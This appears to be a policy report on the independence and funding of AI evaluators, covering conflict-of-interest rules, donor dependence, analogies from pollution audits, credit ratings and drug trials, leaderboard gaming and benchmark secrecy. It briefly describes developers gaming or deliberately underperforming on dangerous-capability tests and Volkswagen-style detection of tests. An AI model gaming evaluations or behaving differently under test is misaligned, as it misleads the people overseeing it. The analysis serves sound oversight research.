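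AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a hostile reading of the standard, quotes several of its other rules. The company under test must not have "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A checklist covers particular conflicts, such as evaluation staff who currently work for the company or a direct competitor. AEF-1 does not forbid a competitor from owning part of the evaluator, but the evaluator must disclose it.

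In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, a letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. More than 200 people eventually signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini, known for her research on bias in facial recognition. Under the letter's terms, a frontier company should not own or govern its evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on the findings. Evaluators should disclose and mitigate other conflicts. These terms would allow a flat fee from the company under test, or funding from a donor who owned shares in it. Accenture would probably not qualify as an evaluator at Anthropic, because the two companies sell services together.

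The letter also asks companies to use several evaluators with different expertise and to give them the same access as senior staff who do comparable work. Companies could redact findings only for a limited time and for a few reasons, such as security and customers' privacy. Evaluators would need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after an unflattering report.

OpenAI's own programme, announced in November, falls well short of this. Staff from four outside organisations will get access to some internal models and training processes. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that one of the four, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. A researcher told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages.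 OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, though the Forum had published its conditions two months earlier.

### Bak-Coleman's criticism

Joe Bak-Coleman, a computational social scientist, doubts that the Forum's members are independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that set up the evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the money came from a charity called "Carboniferous Giving".

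Epoch's largest donor, Coefficient Giving, fits part of this description. Its main backers, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic and have since moved their stake into a non-profit vehicle. Bak-Coleman expects people to cite this transfer in reply, and thinks it misses the point because the structure stays the same. The transfer does matter, because the couple can no longer get richer from those shares, but the money available for charity still depends on what Anthropic is worth. Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 lets donors' stakes go undisclosed.

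His complaint about staff is easier to check against the standard. The journal *PNAS* treats a competing interest as relevant for four years, whereas the AEF-1 checklist covers only jobs held during the evaluation. When METR studied Anthropic in the autumn, one of its evaluators was discussing a job there, and the checklist answer was still "No". However, METR disclosed the job talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source, even though the checklist did not require it to.

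Another of his examples is more damaging to the standard. A METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI among other companies, and the report's checklist omits the earlier job. AEF-1's general rule on relevant conflicts could be read to cover that job, but a checklist is supposed to spare evaluators from judging their own conflicts.

Family ties raise a similar problem. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a lead outside investigator of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR, which took part in the investigation, replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. A checklist that also covered positions under discussion for evaluators and their spouses would give readers fuller information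 in cases like this.

Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 bars the company being tested from controlling its assessor, but doesn't bar that company's competitors from doing so. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still owns shares in Goodfire, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them.

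An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may also soften a report, which may be the hardest problem to fix. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) quotes the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies "to let us back in". Her account is second-hand and names nobody, but the incentive is clear. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) noted that safety testing depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. Donors can replace a lost fee but not access to an unreleased model. In its letter, the Forum asks for protection against retaliation, which ought to cover the loss of access, but only a law could guarantee it.

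People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing him to AEF-1, which became the subject of his second. The Forum could easily close several of the gaps he found by adding questions to the checklist about the past four years, pending job offers and donors' shareholdings. Banning everyone with a recent tie would have much greater drawbacks. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that former lab employees are well suited to this work. Barnes also argues that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at the labs, because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models.

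Bak-Coleman documents many ties but does not show that any evaluator changed or softened a finding because of them. He says the problem is partly perception, and METR's own policy supports this point. Under that policy, staff are told to ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". By that test, a tie can be a problem even if the finding is correct.

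The likely direction of any bias is also unclear. Many of the shared donors and staff have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about catastrophe from AI. Curi reports that critics have singled out both those links and evaluators' closeness to the companies they would police. Close ties to the companies might make an evaluator too lenient, while donors who fear catastrophe might reward alarming results. NPR reports that METR's study of Anthropic alarmed people in the field, which is some evidence against leniency but not against a bias toward alarming results.

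### How long the money lasts

Epoch's published list of donations shows how much an evaluator can depend on one donor. The list covers gifts of $70,000 or more since June 2022, which total about $50 million, excluding one gift with no stated amount. Coefficient Giving provided $47.8 million of that, or about 96%. Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch's total income is lower because Epoch also earns fees, but no other donor on the list has given as much as $1 million. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, Epoch would have to shrink or sell much more work to the companies it tests.

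The ARC Prize Foundation draws its support from a wider range of donors. The amounts on its March list add up to about $714,000, of which Google's gift was 14%. But that total is small, which limits the foundation's testing. Its policy is to spend no more than $10,000 on a run and to use a single run instead of an average. Its test of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $26,000, so it must have made an exception or counted the cost differently.

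Donors can also disappear suddenly. The Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had committed about $160 million by September 2022. Two months later FTX, which had also been one of Anthropic's largest investors, collapsed. The Alignment Research Center, where METR was then based, said it would return a $1.25 million grant from FTX's foundation.

Today's donors are exposed to AI companies in a similar way. If Anthropic and OpenAI share prices fell by half and their employees' gifts fell in proportion, Transluce would lose 19% of its revenue, based on its 2025 mix of donors, even if every other donor gave the same amount. An evaluator in that position could reduce its own funding by publishing something that frightened investors. In a boom, the same link helps, because donors have more to give when staff and model time cost evaluators more.

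Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support independent assessment, which is part of their case for a common fund. An endowment would deal with the unpredictability, since an evaluator could cover its costs from investment income regardless of what its donors did next. But at a payout of 4% a year, renewing a single hard test at $3 million a year would take an endowment of $75 million, 1.5 times the total of all the gifts on Epoch's list.

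## Whether the payer changes the result

Replacing developers' money with taxes, a levy or a large endowment would be expensive or politically difficult, so it matters how much the payer affects a result. The best evidence comes from outside AI, from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in the factory's smoke and waste water, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. On paper, an audit firm cannot serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and it can lose its licence for inaccurate reports.

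Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year trial with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half the plants at random and changed four things for them:

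- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Teams from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

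Near the end, the same teams took repeat readings at plants under the usual system, without having warned the auditors that they might. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat readings put 59% of them over it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings under the usual system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit, compared with about 5% under the new one. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so better auditors alone don't explain the improvement.

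Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few extreme readings account for much of the average reduction, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1%.

The trial shows that reform can make auditors more honest, but it does not isolate the effect of who pays. It had too few plants to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some of the changes would work alone. Paying auditors from a central pool would achieve little if plants could still choose a lenient one, and an auditor whom nobody checked could take a higher fee without doing better work.

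Two further comparisons, though weaker evidence than the randomised design, suggest that checking mattered. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonuses began. At plants under the usual system, auditors reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a repeat visit. Those plants still chose and paid their own auditors, so checks may improve honesty even when the payer stays the same.

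The researchers also raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the trial did not test whether polluters would have paid into the pool, or tried to control it if they had.

### Credit ratings

Bond ratings offer a cleaner comparison of payers, though without random assignment. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while its rival S&P continued to charge investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher until S&P also began charging issuers, after which S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

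The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The rise occurred only among bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general change in the bond market cannot explain the result.

But higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that the two agencies became relatively better and quicker at predicting defaults after they switched to charging issuers. One plausible reason is that companies shared more information with an agency they had hired. AI evaluators face the same trade-off when a developer offers them money along with unusually good access.

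Issuer-paid ratings failed badly in the 2008 financial crisis, particularly on collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools loans or bonds and sells claims on them in slices, and the safest slices lose money last. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs with data from one of the three large rating agencies. They compared the share of each deal that the agency's model would have rated AAA, the top grade, with the share the agency actually rated AAA.

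On average, the agency gave the top grade, AAA, to an extra 12.1% of the deal beyond what its model supported. It adjusted the model's answer upwards in 84% of cases, and deals with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. Griffin and Tang estimate that the average AAA slice would have been rated BBB, near the bottom of investment grade, if the agency had followed its model and its published standards. The banks that designed the deals could also run the agency's software before asking for a rating, so they often knew the likely result. According to *The Credit Rating Crisis*, more than 11,000 of the downgrades in 2007 and 2008 were of securities that had been rated AAA.

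That study alone can't show that the fees caused the adjustments, because it doesn't include an agency paid by investors for comparison. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that agencies adjusted their ratings upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient, which looks a lot like competition for customers.

Charging investors instead would not remove the problem. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that such ratings tend to favour the client's investment position. An investor who has bet against a company, for example, would welcome a harsh rating. Scrutiny from the company's other investors reduced the bias. Governments and donors also have preferences, as the political pressure on CAISI showed, so an evaluator needs safeguards whoever pays.

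### Drug trials

Medicine has the largest body of evidence. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked. They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, although Cochrane rates the evidence for that figure as low quality.

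The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often, a problem that checking only the methods would not have revealed.

Companies may sponsor trials of better drugs, which would produce the same pattern without any bias. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) accounts for this by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by its manufacturer, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across the sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial.

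Most of that gap seems to come from unpublished trials. Companies' trials were more likely to be published when their own drug did well. Oostrom estimates that this publication bias explains between 50% and 90% of the effect, depending on how many trials remain hidden. Measurable features of the trials, such as dose and length, explain about 4%, although that estimate is very imprecise.

From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish a trial unless the researchers had registered it before enrolling patients. The sponsorship effect then shrank, even though companies kept paying for trials. Other transparency rules were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

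### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The closest AI equivalent of an unpublished trial is an unpublished score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) looked for such scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous models. Their data cover about 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 developers. They found that a developer could test several unreleased versions of a model under false names and publish the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 versions on the main site before releasing Llama 4 and Google tested 10, while academic laboratories tested none.

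Choosing the best score raises the reported rating even if all the versions are identical, because each rating includes some random error and the highest is probably inflated by it. After 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the best of 27 identical copies should score about two standard errors, or 12 points, too high. Against an equal opponent, that would make an expected win rate of 50% look like about 52%.

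Arena, the company that runs the site, reached a similar figure in its reply to the study. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain fades as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues suggest much larger gains, but their figures are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

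In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the company objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assume the versions differ. It also argued that helping a developer find its best version is part of a benchmark's job. That is fair if customers get the version that earned the score. In April 2025, however, Meta advertised the Arena score of an experimental Llama 4 model tuned for conversation, which was not the model it released.

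Singh and colleagues also tried private testing. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped and that the difference was ordinary noise. It probably was, but a developer allowed to choose could have published the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

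Frequent testing also gives developers more data from the site. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI together received about 40% of it. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The company that runs the site points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to the live site.

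Arena denied favouring large developers. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit several versions, and that it had helped the AI company Cohere test nine in 2025. For developers that had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it promised to mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response had not addressed the main issue, that companies could pick their best score and hide the rest. New votes gradually remove the luck from a score, but a model gets much of its publicity on launch day.

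Many of the study's authors, including both lead authors, worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The study is also limited evidence about payment, because most of its data come from before Arena became a company. Large developers had more versions to test, and the site showed the strongest models more often because visitors liked them, so an evaluator can evidently give its biggest participants an advantage without selling them anything. Arena now sells to developers, which gives it a further reason to keep them happy, but the study did not test whether this has affected the rankings.

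### How a payer can influence an automated test

The CDO analysts could override their model. Marking by a program that compares an AI model's answer with the correct one allows no such discretion, so a payer who wants a better score has to act before or after the marking.

A payer can change the result by choosing the tasks. If five equally good models take 20 tests, each should come first on about four by chance, and its developer could fill an announcement with those four. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Some of this variety is legitimate, since developers replace saturated tests and build models for different purposes. But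 it still lets developers choose flattering tests, and it makes rival models hard to compare.

A payer may also see the questions early, as OpenAI did with most of FrontierMath. Even without the exact questions, a developer can learn what scores well on a test. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena.

The way testers prompt and equip a model can greatly change its score. With OpenAI's own scaffold (the software around the model), GPT-6 Astra got a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, far above its result with the standard scaffold. A developer that wants to advertise a model will use the best scaffold available. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the same developer may benefit from a low score, and it can get one by putting too little effort into the test. Outside testers can also get a score that is too low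 if they have little time, and Kalkar and colleagues cite complaints that developers demand very fast results.

A payer can decide which results to publish. It may withhold all of a test's results, publish only the best of several runs, or report the score of a version that customers cannot use.

Danger testing still relies heavily on human judgment. Experts have to decide whether a model's advice would help a novice make a virus, and somebody has to decide whether a score of 60% means the model is safe to release. Sponsored drug studies suggest that the payer could influence these judgments, because their conclusions were more favorable than their own results supported. The annual audits that Illinois will require depend even more on judgment, so they are more like the Gujarat audits than a mathematics benchmark is.

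### Which remedies need a different payer

Much of this influence comes from control that usually accompanies payment but that a contract or a law could separate from it.

| How a payer can influence the result | Remedy | Does it need a different payer? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the evaluator or the tasks | An outside body assigns them | Not for the evaluator, but often for building new tests |
| Seeing the items early | The evaluator keeps a held-out set | No, if the payer gives up access |
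| Prompting and equipping the model too well or too poorly | A second team repeats some runs | Only for the repeat runs |
| Publishing selectively | Advance registration and a duty to publish | No |

An AI regulator could assign an evaluator at a fixed price and bill the developer, much as Britain's financial regulator can with its outside experts. The price would have to cover proper work, because the cheap audits in Gujarat left little money for measurements. A pooled fund would make the evaluator more independent of the developer, since it would not have to chase the developer for payment or offer favours to get it.

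Assigning tasks is harder because somebody has to build them first, and private payers have little reason to fund comparisons between rivals or tests for catastrophic risks. A different payer matters a great deal here, even if every existing test is run honestly, because without one, these tests may never be built.

Keeping a test set private depends mainly on whether the evaluator can refuse to hand it over. A developer could pay for a test and agree never to see the questions. An evaluator with only one possible sponsor would struggle to insist on those terms, so a common rule would help. Changing the payer would not fully protect the questions, because evaluators often have to send them to the developer's servers to test a model. Singh and colleagues note that developers who host their own models on Chatbot Arena can collect every question those models receive.

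Repeating a sample of runs is relatively cheap. If a second team checks a random 20% of results, as in Gujarat, an evaluator who falsifies ten of them has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping every check. For 100 runs of PaperBench at $9,500 each, the evaluation would cost $950,000 and the checks another $190,000. The developer could pay for the evaluation and a public body or fund could pay for the checks, so that the checkers did not depend on the developer. The checkers would need to test the version on sale under the original conditions, then try a stronger scaffold to see whether the first team had made enough effort.

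A rule would do more than new money to prevent selective publication. Evaluators could register the model version, the test, the scaffold and the number of runs before starting, and then publish all the scores. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena ban developers from withdrawing scores and limit how many versions each can test at once, suggesting a maximum of three. Requiring developers to publish every internal test would be unworkable, because they test constantly while they build a model, and it might discourage them from looking for problems. A more practical rule would cover outside evaluations and any benchmark that a developer uses in its advertising.

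Such a rule also needs enforcement. US law has required many drug trials to report their results since 2007, but Oostrom cites estimates that fewer than half comply and notes that the government had never imposed a fine.

These remedies work best for scores that a second team can reproduce. When two experts disagree about whether a model is dangerous, a repeat test may not show which of them is biased. For evaluations that rely heavily on judgment, copying the whole Gujarat package, including the central pool, would be safer, because nobody knows which part made the auditors honest.

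## Whether hard tests should be public

Anyone can look up models' FrontierMath scores, but OpenAI owns the questions and few outsiders have seen them. Whether that counts as a public test depends on which of four meanings of "public" one uses.

Open items are questions and answers that anyone can read. A small laboratory can run a test made of open items without asking permission, and outsiders can find mistakes in the test. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, had enough faulty questions that other researchers produced a corrected version. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version. Outsiders could not have discovered this if the questions had been secret. But open items can end up in training data, and some are dangerous to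 publish.

Open methods let people see what a test is meant to measure, how its makers chose the questions, and how they score the answers. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) criticises Humanity's Last Exam for keeping only questions that a particular group of models had failed. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each solve half of a large pool of questions, and the test's makers keep only those that A failed. A will score zero and B will probably do better. Readers can allow for this bias only if they know how the questions were chosen. But developers can also study the methods and look for ways to exploit them.

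Open results are scores that anyone can read, ideally published with the exact model version. Buyers and regulators need them, but a ranking of models by hacking ability could also help a criminal choose one.

Public ownership means a government or another public body controls the test. A sponsor then cannot buy the questions, but politicians may interfere, and the owner may still keep everything secret. For example, the US government owns its new cyber tests and has classified how they work.

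Existing tests combine these features in different ways. The table draws partly on case studies by Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*

| Test | Items | Methods | Results | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | Mostly open | Open | Open | Stanford University |
| NIST's face-recognition tests | Hidden | Mostly open | Open | US government |
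| Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards | Hidden | Partly open | Open | Scale AI |
| FrontierMath | Mostly hidden, except from OpenAI | Mostly open | Open | OpenAI |

### Why hide the questions

The usual reason for keeping a test private is contamination. Truong and colleagues cite an early check on GPT-4, which solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site and none of ten recent ones. Cruz and Aji cite a study that wrote new arithmetic problems to match GSM8K. Some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on the new problems, which suggests they had partly learned the old ones.

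AI tests are harder to keep secret than school exams, because a developer's servers can store every question an evaluator sends, while a student who sits the SAT, the American university entrance test, remembers a few at most. Truong and colleagues therefore argue that hidden questions need constant upkeep, such as rotating them or writing new ones.

Some test items are also hazardous. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that tests in fields such as cybersecurity may contain harmful information. An answer key good enough to reveal a model's mistakes in dangerous work could also help a person correct the same mistakes. Evaluators can safely publish a maths problem once they stop using it, but a hazardous item may stay hazardous for decades.

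Economic theory also offers an argument for keeping secret how a test weights different skills. A developer that knows coding makes up 70% of a score will concentrate on coding, but one that knows only that the weight could be high or low has a reason to improve more broadly. Truong and colleagues describe a model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which this kind of uncertainty works better than the best transparent scheme. The result holds only if the developer dislikes risk and knows more than the evaluator about its own strengths. Theories of this kind tend to favour secrecy when they assume that developers respond to a test by gaming it. Openness looks more attractive if developers respond by making better models.

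### Hidden questions, open procedures

Truong and colleagues propose a compromise in which evaluators hide a benchmark's content but publish its design. The content includes the questions, answers and exact scoring rule, while the design covers what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The College Board does roughly this with the SAT, keeping live questions secret but publishing detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST keeps its face-recognition images secret, often even after a test has ended, but publishes detailed reports, including one on how error rates differ between demographic groups.

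These cases show that people can come to trust a test without seeing its questions, but not that the compromise works better than the alternatives, because Truong and colleagues did not compare how long different kinds of benchmark last or how much people trust them. NIST and the College Board also had decades to earn their reputations.

Esposito and Zhang reach a similar conclusion by extending their model of how benchmarks decay. In simplified form, a benchmark's validity next month is

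B(next) = (1 − δ) × B(now) + A

where δ is the share of validity it loses each month and A is what its keepers add by renewing it. Esposito and Zhang assume that publishing items increases δ, because developers can train on them. They also assume that publishing procedures increases A, by making the benchmark's keepers more accountable. So does making the keepers independent of the companies they test.

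If renewal (A) and the loss rate (δ) stay constant, validity settles at A/δ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benchmark gains 10 units of validity a month. If it loses 10% a month with hidden items, its validity settles at 100 units. If publishing the items raises the loss to 30%, validity settles at about 33. If the maintainers hide the items but publish their procedures, and the extra scrutiny raises the monthly gain to 12 units, validity settles at 120.

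The algebra is sound, but the conclusion follows from assumptions that Esposito and Zhang do not test. Their data on experts' pay have no bearing on secrecy. The model also leaves out the main benefit of open items, that outsiders can correct them, as they did with GSM8K. In the invented example, publishing the items would have to triple the rate of renewal to make up for the faster decay. Such an increase seems unlikely for a frontier test, where developers have the most to gain from leaked questions. It is more plausible for an inexpensive test that thousands of students use.

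Publishing test procedures may also do harm. Bucknall and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected the official US emissions test from clues such as speed and steering wheel position. The cars controlled their pollution properly only during the test. Volkswagen could hardly have done this so precisely without knowing the procedure in detail. An evaluator can reduce the risk by publishing what it measures and how it checks its items, while varying the exact conditions of each test.

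A simulation by Dave and colleagues points to another way hidden tests can go wrong. They modelled six AI developers competing for 51 groups of customers, with 13 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they compared a model's score with how well it served the customers who most needed the skills involved. Hiding the questions made the two match more closely on ten benchmarks but less closely on three. One of the three was a test of clinical reasoning, whose hidden version gave less credit for medical knowledge and more for general reasoning. The simulated models were better at general reasoning, so their scores rose even though they were no more useful to doctors.

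Dave and colleagues built this shift into the simulation by assuming that hidden questions test a somewhat different mix of skills. When they hid the questions but kept the mix the same, the pattern disappeared. They treat the result as a hypothesis and have not tested it on real leaderboards. The hypothesis still gives evaluators a good reason to publish evidence that a hidden version measures the same thing as the public one, because outsiders have no other way to find out.

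### Exams that open afterwards

An evaluator can also hide questions temporarily. Wohnig and colleagues propose PeerBench, a shared test that many independent contributors would continually renew, and have built a prototype. In each round, which might last a month, contributors write secret questions and publish a digital fingerprint of them. The fingerprint does not reveal the questions, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them. The contributors then test the models and immediately release some of the questions, chosen using a public source of random numbers, so that other contributors can repeat those tests. At the end of the round, everyone publishes everything and retires the questions.

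Wohnig and colleagues propose that contributors put down a deposit, which they can lose for cheating, and that those with better reputations have more influence on the final scores. They would keep old questions public so researchers could still use them to improve their models.

The fingerprint proves that a contributor did not change the questions later, but the contributor could still have shown them to a favoured developer beforehand. Wohnig and colleagues hope to detect this by comparing different contributors' scores, though they leave the design of a collusion-resistant scoring system to future work.

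PeerBench would also use up questions quickly. Replacing a test every month would cost eight times as much as replacing it every eight months. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that good questions are hard to write and that some reuse may be necessary. Volunteers might write ordinary questions cheaply, but they would struggle to produce expert ones that quickly.

Cruz and Aji prefer an occasional event, modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers would commit to one version of a model before seeing any tasks or knowing what types to expect. The organisers would run every model with the same software and publish the tasks afterwards. Each developer would get one attempt, which would prevent it from testing 27 versions and publishing the best. An annual event would need far fewer questions than a monthly one, but a model released the week after would wait nearly a year for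 its score.

Neither plan suits hazardous items, which nobody should publish at the end of a round.

### When both sides have secrets

Evaluators want to keep their questions secret from developers. But a leading model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are too valuable for most companies to hand over, so the questions usually go to the developer instead. Some companies offer not to store what customers send, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that evaluators can verify this. For that reason, the ARC Prize team tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and kept its most secret set off the company's servers.

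The evaluator, in turn, needs to know that the model it tested is the one customers will get, and some danger tests require a version without the usual safeguards. The developer wants to check that evaluators are following the agreed rules, which is hard to do without watching them work.

Bucknall and colleagues discuss three possible solutions. Both sides could give their secrets to a trusted intermediary, although developers may be unwilling to give up that much control. Cryptography might one day let a developer prove that it had not recorded the questions, but Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work that had achieved this. Secure hardware could run the test in a sealed part of a chip that neither side can inspect. An early demonstration did this for a simple benchmark, but it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

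Secrecy can also make a test worse. After METR's predecessor tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more problems if it had known more about their approach. Giving evaluators more access to the model might provide much of that benefit without revealing the questions, though they would spend time rediscovering things the developer already knew.

### Do good tests speed up AI?

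Some people who worry about AI risk object to building good capability tests at all, because a test gives developers a target and an impressive score attracts investors. *Measuring is not enough anymore* (2026) is by someone who built one of the tasks METR uses to measure how long a job AI agents can complete, and who is now "less proud" of that work. Two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia used METR's graph of these measurements to argue that the performance of long-running agents was the one exponential curve to bet on. The essay compares the graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies came to treat that trend as a schedule and invested enough to keep up with it.

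There is good evidence that benchmarks influence what researchers work on. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up, and much of the field soon switched to neural networks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites work showing that research has become concentrated on a few datasets from powerful institutions, and the argument that a dominant benchmark favours methods that happen to suit its quirks. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI systems may still be poor at learning continually over long periods partly because nobody has a strong test for it.

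This evidence concerns the direction of research more than its overall speed. To show that a test sped research up, we would need to know what researchers and investors would have done without it. Sequoia may have wanted to invest in agents anyway and found METR's graph a convenient illustration. Leading developers also have many internal tests, so another public one may not help them much.

The main reply is that governments and the public need good measurements to respond to AI at all. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, was preparing to pay for new capability tests. Its grantmaker Ajeya Cotra expected the tests to bring superhuman AI somewhat sooner, but thought their benefits would outweigh that harm. Tests could convince people that powerful AI was close, if that was true, and let governments tie precautions to what models could do. Cotra asked 47 experienced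 people working on AI risk for their opinions of the plan (*Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, 2023). Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative.

The survey shows that the plan had broad support among people who take the danger seriously. It does not measure acceleration, and Cotra chose whom to ask. Eleven respondents also said their first instinct was to feel torn. One of the supporters, Jonathan Uesato, was even more confident about dangerous-capability tests, which do less to advance general abilities. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* later reported that several benchmarks from that round had already been used in testing leading models before release. That shows someone found the tests useful, but not that they changed any release decision.

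Hiding the questions would do little to answer this objection, because the investors were responding to published results. Withholding the results might slow investment slightly, but everyone else would lose access to them too. Funders can reduce the risk more sensibly by choosing what to test. The essay, for example, still supports tests of how easily people can monitor an AI system, because a developer that tries to do well on them will make its models easier to oversee.

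### Who has to prove what

People who want governments to ban superintelligent AI raise a more radical objection, that testing puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. A developer can usually release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, and charities and taxpayers pay for much of the search for those dangers. Since leading experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, these critics think developers should have to prove their work is safe before they continue.

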